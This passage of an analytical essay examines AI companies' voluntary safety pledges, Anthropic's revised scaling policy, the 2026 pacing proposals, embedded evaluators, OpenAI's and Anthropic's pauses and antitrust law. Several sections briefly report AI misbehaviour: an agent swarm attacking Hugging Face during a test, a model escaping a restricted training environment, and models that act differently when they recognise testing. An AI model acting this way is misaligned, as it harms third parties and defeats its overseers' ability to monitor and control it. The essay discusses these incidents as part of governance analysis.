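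That is a promise about pace, but each company set its own threshold and judged whether its models had crossed it. The text contains no penalties and lets companies change their approach if they explain why in public. Two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), don't seem to have kept even the promise to publish a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that neither had a published framework.

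At the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023, four major developers agreed to let government testers try their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to provide that access as of late April 2024.

### How well companies kept their word to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

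The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The commitments suited large model developers better than companies that build few models of their own, so membership may not explain the gap.

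The 16 companies scored highest, 92% on average, on helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but many got those points automatically because they made no models that produced either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also advertises them. The companies scored lowest, 17% on average, on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

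These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security methods secret. But the scoring was generous where the promises were vague. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

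Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but almost every leading US developer signed the White House commitments, and nobody had measured their practices beforehand.

### If this capability, then this safeguard

Most of the promises that could slow a developer down are in its safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's central promise is that if one of Anthropic's models gains a certain dangerous capability, it must have certain safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to block requests for that help and protect the model's weights against most thieves. Anthropic called this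 level of protection ASL-3 and first activated it in May 2025.

The promise affected the pace of development because it also covered what would happen if the safeguards weren't ready. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same protection, or else it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

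A promise of this kind requires little of a company until the capability appears, so a company that doubts the danger can sign it as readily as one that fears it. But it is hard to tell when the capability has appeared. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing didn't prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic chose to apply the safeguards anyway, but says its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments had the same difficulty when they didn't know where the danger began.

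A company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one set of tests three days after the three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time and judged the added risk to be small. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning from experience or lowering its standards.

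### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's framework allowed for competition from the start. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. By May 2025, a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

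OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gained a similar clause in April 2025. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others can lower their safeguards.

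Both companies reason that one more unsafe model adds little danger if the world already has one. This is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist who can get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. It is much less convincing for accidents. If each careless developer has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI, two of them create a 19% risk, so the second adds nearly as much danger as the first.

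### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its commitment to pause training. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger safeguards for future models are in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

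Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer paused while others raced ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. It also cites the ambiguous tests, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that no company could provide alone, such as security against the world's most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently impossible. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

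The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but it hasn't yet done so itself. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is level or ahead, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a developer to hurry.

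This is a conditional pledge, which can work well in a stag hunt. The old policy was also conditional, because of its footnote, so the important change is to the default. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to be common. In that case the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, while the new one leaves Anthropic free to continue without them.

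The company kept its existing protections, including ASL-3. It also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and to publish safety goals, though these are not "hard commitments". In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that, so the statement gives rivals no assurance that it will.

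Critics called the change a broken promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote about it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One critic commented there that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause alone, but replied that he had always expected such promises to work mainly by leading to regulation. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They think it is better to be honest than to keep a written commitment and ignore it in practice.

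They are probably right about honesty, but their argument also shows that the promise was worth little to other developers, because a rival that expected Anthropic to carry on regardless had no reason to slow down in return.

### The July 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers said that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its commitments. In OpenAI's case, the reviewers were referring to the clause about rivals, but the change is milder because OpenAI still requires safeguards during development for models that reach "Critical", its highest danger level.

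Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers. Their evidence runs up to 3 June 2026 and comes from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The grades run from A to F, and the table shows the overall grade and the grades for two of the six categories behind it.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
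|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, so it is not a neutral judge. Its president, Max Tegmark, argued in 2025 that legally binding safety standards were the only solution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

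These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks. The index describes a similar reversal on military work, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned and now pursue.

### What the pledges achieved

The best argument for the pledges is that they spread useful practices. Anthropic published the first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters for weapons-related requests, and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models.

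Anthropic is describing its own success, and companies might have adopted some of these practices anyway to protect their reputations. Still, safety staff have a stronger argument for finishing a safeguard when their company's framework requires it before launch. This seems to have worked while the safeguards were not too burdensome. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard at what it calls reasonable cost, and it withdrew its pause commitment before having to act on it.

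Legislators also built on the frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Both laws apply to companies that are large enough, whether or not they signed a pledge.

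Suppose a developer's framework says that outside experts will test every major model, and the developer then skips a test. If that were only a voluntary promise, the main consequence would be embarrassment. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could take the company to court. But the law also lets the developer drop outside testing from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company must therefore keep its current promises but is largely free to weaken them. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

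The threat of fines may encourage companies to promise less, since a company is less likely to be fined over a framework that commits it to little. Anthropic and OpenAI now both set out their legal duties in documents separate from their main frameworks. OpenAI says its main framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, so it could break that framework without breaking the law.

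The Future of Life Institute noted that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Four of those five are the companies it criticised for retreating from commitments to pause. Legal pressure seems to have improved disclosure without making developers more willing to pause. Neither state law limits how capable a model can be or requires anyone to pause, so a developer that wants to slow down still has to worry about rivals that don't.

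## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier development

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work. But by early December, no agreement limited how fast any developer could go.

### Calls to slow down

In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did the same. It argued, as it had in February, that a lab achieves little by stopping alone. According to a summary from Fudan University, it concluded that labs in several countries would have to stop together and be able to check on each other. Anthropic was in effect describing a stag hunt, but it didn't promise to pause. A conditional pledge would have to specify which labs must stop, for how long and on what evidence. Also in June, OpenAI asked governments for an international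 body on AI, but the request didn't commit OpenAI to anything.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also asked somebody else to act, requesting that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The statement eventually had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. These leaders have some control over how fast their companies move, but the statement didn't ask them to use it.

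Critics objected that the industry was asking the US government to stop work it could stop itself, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, challenged the companies to slow down without the government. According to the statement they were criticizing, competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. Both sides were partly right, because OpenAI did slow down alone within weeks, but only briefly and only in part of its work.

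By September, company leaders were talking about a slowdown of their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that labs may need to slow down when they can't show that their systems are safe (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*, 2026). Two days later, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui added that getting them to agree might be difficult.

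On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a test. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thought researchers could learn much more from the 2026 models, so an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

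Amodei proposed three steps, only one of which bound Anthropic. Under that step, Anthropic immediately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's level of access. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes that difficult. Finally, he wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

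Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Altman went furthest, promising that OpenAI would take in evaluators on the same terms, as the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies at the meeting as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They promised four layers of oversight for frontier AI:

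- internal controls
- internal audits
- reviews by independent outside auditors or evaluators
- oversight by the company's board

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has no penalty or enforcer, and Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. None of its four promises limits the speed of development, so a company could keep all of them while doubling the computing power it uses for training.

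The promise of outside reviews is the most useful of the four because it could let the companies check on each other. It resembles INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, except that nobody has to act on what an AI company's reviewers find. The White House was considering whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation, so this is another promise that companies made while facing a possible law.

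### The essays of 30 November

Two months later, Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five elements for a US law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. The law would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It would be coercive, but Amodei presented Anthropic's restraint as a first step towards following it voluntarily.

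Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. That would give people some time to study the model first.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. He may think others will never verifiably pause, or he may object only to a complete stop. Either way, a rival that read both statements would have trouble predicting how Anthropic would respond to an offer to pause.

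*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to commit to that. This is a serious statement, but OpenAI itself would judge whether control was at risk.

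OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. One number is easier to compare than a long list of tests. But a model can become more capable through later training on tasks without getting better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could miss those gains. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

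### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before customers get it. The risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports that conclusion, because the problem arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

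Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can watch a model during training and question the staff who build it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place in some banks, and calls them the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the six evaluators publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

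Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR seems a better fit for the role than Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also engaged. Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI and, like Anthropic, it expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are still no standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

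OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Their access is narrower. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

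An agreement on pace depends on whether evaluators can tell rivals how fast a company is moving soon enough for them to retaliate in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe. METR has shown that evaluators can at least measure a company's speed. In November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR published an estimate of how quickly the company was improving its models. The first assessments at OpenAI are mainly about whether models misbehave and whether monitors would notice, so they may not reveal whether OpenAI has sped up.

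### What the companies held back

OpenAI acted first, announcing a slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the Hugging Face attack and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Some of that work had since resumed, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Liu also reports that new monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%.

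The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI commercially. Liu reports that its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, and that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that only later ones would be delayed. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

OpenAI paused for a second time later that month, after a model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. This time it stopped training and testing its most capable models. It later said, without giving a figure, that it had done so "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses followed failures in OpenAI's own systems, and a company that cared only about its own security might have done the same.

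By contrast, Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.) Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved staff to security work, fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also put off the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

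Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the wait as experimental. Even the shorter period that Amodei recommends for a law is more than four times as long. The gap is a rough sign of how much longer Anthropic would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too.

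Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord, but no comparable pause or waiting period at any of them was publicly known by early December.

### Did the frontier slow down?

Anthropic's training delay has probably not slowed development by much. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate compares one year with the next, so it can't show the effect of a delay that began the same month. But at double the old pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still achieve in a year what used to take about 21 months.

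Anthropic isn't standing still, because its other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much difference the measures make. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep running experiments in the meantime and use what they learn once training starts. The waiting period does more:

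| Waiting period for each new model | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are middle estimates from wide ranges. They assume the wait stays in force throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development. The figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that it applies to every small improvement. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, including a halt to AI research while governments negotiate, so it may be inclined to find these measures too small. Even so, Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

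An example shows why a wait has this effect. Suppose that a company's current model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that the next model would make it three times as fast. In 14 days of waiting, the company does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of the 42 it could have done with the new model. Once it has the new model, it makes up the missing 14 days' worth in just under five days. Each wait therefore sets the company back about five days, and these delays add up as one model follows another. The delay is longer when the new model is a bigger improvement. If that model made research ten times as fast, the same 14-day wait would set the company back about 11 days.

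The pause on releases protects the public from a model that isn't ready, but it is less useful for slowing the frontier because a developer can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Restraint without an agreement

*We Must Pace the Frontier* told every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how that could work. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work. Other developers are told and pause related work too, and nobody resumes until safeguards are in place. OpenAI's pause in August was public knowledge, but its rivals didn't announce matching pauses. Anthropic's training delay came three months later and was its own decision. Neither company had made its restraint depend on the other's, so neither could accuse the other of defecting.

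These acts are still arguably the beginning of an agreement. Companies that have never cooperated have little reason to trust each other with a long pause, and small steps let them find out who will reciprocate. A step that puts a company at a disadvantage is also better evidence of its intentions than a statement, because a company that didn't intend to slow down would be less likely to take it. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Such steps would be more convincing if evaluators could confirm that the company had waited.

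Amodei also thinks good practices can spread without any agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators fits this theory, but the terms OpenAI later agreed to suggest a company can copy a promise more easily than the practice behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race to have this influence, and so encourages others to race as well.

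A less charitable reading is that the companies gave up very little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and moved its computing power to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. In August, some people raised a similar doubt about OpenAI, suggesting that a safety pause could be a good excuse for a training run that was going badly. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it became a public company. Shares move for many reasons, but we would not expect this rise if investors thought Anthropic had just given up its position in the race.

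Both readings could be partly true. The 18,000 fixes and the added monitoring are real work, and OpenAI's August pause is hard to explain as a way to please its investors. But so far the companies have chosen restraint that they could accept without serious harm to their business. The evidence of trust would be stronger if a rival adopted the 14-day wait and Anthropic then lengthened its own. Better still, Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days as soon as the other four frontier developers that signed the Accord promised to do the same and let evaluators check. This conditional pledge would answer Sacks's challenge without requiring any company to slow down alone.

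One obstacle is that each developer may consider itself the safest. Another commenter on the same post, defending Anthropic, supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and only 60% if somebody else does. On those numbers, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But if OpenAI believes the same about itself, it will keep going too, and at least one of them must be wrong. Evaluators who worked at both companies, as METR now does, could help by comparing their safety practices.

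### Pace without direction

None of these commitments requires a company to favour AI that assists people over AI that replaces them. Amodei's September essay lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI, but his three steps deal with safety. Anthropic addressed job losses in a June policy framework, which included wage insurance, capital accounts, tax incentives and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). These measures would help people after AI had disrupted their work, and most would need a government to provide them.

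OpenAI comes closer when it writes that AI should "maximize human empowerment", but its proposed limits are meant to keep people in control of AI rather than to protect their jobs. The most promising idea for workers is that the limits could rise as people become more capable, which might give developers a reason to build AI that teaches people or extends their skills. This would depend on how human ability was measured. If people could use AI during the test, every better model would help raise its own limit. If they had to work unaided, as in the test that *Cognitive Debt* proposes, developers would gain only from AI that left people more skilled.

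Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts the work that AI may do, but only in one occupation, AI research, and for safety reasons. During those two weeks, the company can't use the new model on that work, either to assist its researchers or to replace them.

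## Competition law and the charge of self-dealing

Even if every frontier developer wanted to slow down, US law might forbid them to agree on it. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is such an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, developers A and B each get a payoff of 3 when both hold back. That payoff could come from avoiding a disaster, or from saving money on research while customers put up with older products. If there was no disaster to avoid, the companies gain at their customers' expense.

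### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because developers would be promising each other not to develop and release products. The per se rule might still not apply, since courts sometimes decline to use it for arrangements they have little experience of.

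Developers could lose even under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't justify a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. The case for pacing AI rests on much the same argument about the dangers of competition.

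Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI agreements, because the risks are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who had no part in hiring the engineer, and the court still struck down the society's rule. Developers would probably do better to argue that cooperation improves their products, which courts count as a benefit, though that argument suits joint testing much better than a joint pause.

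### From sharing findings to limiting training

Sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. A developer that discovers a way to get weapons instructions out of a model can warn the others without affecting anyone's prices or launch dates. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025 (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But if developers also share release dates or pricing plans along with such warnings, that information could help them collude even without a formal agreement.

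Joint testing is slightly riskier, because rivals may learn about each other's upcoming products. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would catch problems earlier but would also show each company how good the other's next product was. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 offers some protection by putting joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the authorities can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

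The 1993 law also protects bodies that develop technical standards, so developers could write a common test, such as one for whether a model helps hackers. A promise not to release any model that failed the test would be legally riskier, because the law's protection for joint research doesn't cover agreements that restrict how the partners market or supply their products. A release standard can also shut out newcomers, for instance if the test costs more than a start-up can afford.

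An agreed limit on training carries the most antitrust risk of the four. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because there is no agreement. If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court could hold it illegal per se. If each signs separately with the same auditor, they have a better defence, but one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work.

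The law therefore conflicts with much of the theory of how to make agreements last. Notification, verification and penalties help a pause to hold, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Vague expressions of mutual support are legally safer but much less useful to a developer that wants to know whether its rivals have stopped.

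An agreement on the direction of AI could have the same problem. Developers who agreed to sell AI only as an aid to professionals would be restricting what customers could buy. Protecting jobs would be a weak defence, because it isn't a benefit to competition. Union contracts like those of the dockworkers and writers carry less legal risk, since US antitrust law largely exempts collective bargaining.

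### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

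The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes its claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' support as acceptance, and they cite his remark that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If that last argument succeeds, companies will avoid asking publicly whether cooperation is legal.

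The plaintiffs must first show that there was an agreement. Courts don't treat companies as conspirators merely because they watch each other and behave alike, and none of the September statements set a limit on anyone's training. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be a remark by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Much depends on what the three companies were working on, since joint safety tests would be far easier to defend than a shared timetable.

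Harm is even harder to prove. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. To win damages, they must show that they have lost something themselves, even if the agreement is illegal per se. They would have to show that the AI they received was worse than what they would have had without the agreement, which is difficult when METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. An injunction is easier to get because the plaintiffs need only show that they are threatened with a loss.

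If, hypothetically, ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the damages would be $120 million, or $360 million once tripled. Companies with billions in quarterly revenue could afford that. Felstead thinks their lawyers would also worry about years of litigation, further class actions and lawsuits by individual states, which don't have to follow federal policy. No ruling in the case had been publicly reported by early December.

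### The request for an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption to start work on safety. That position is reasonable if the work is testing and sharing findings, but poor if it includes a limit on training. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

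*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law by the time the consumers sued.

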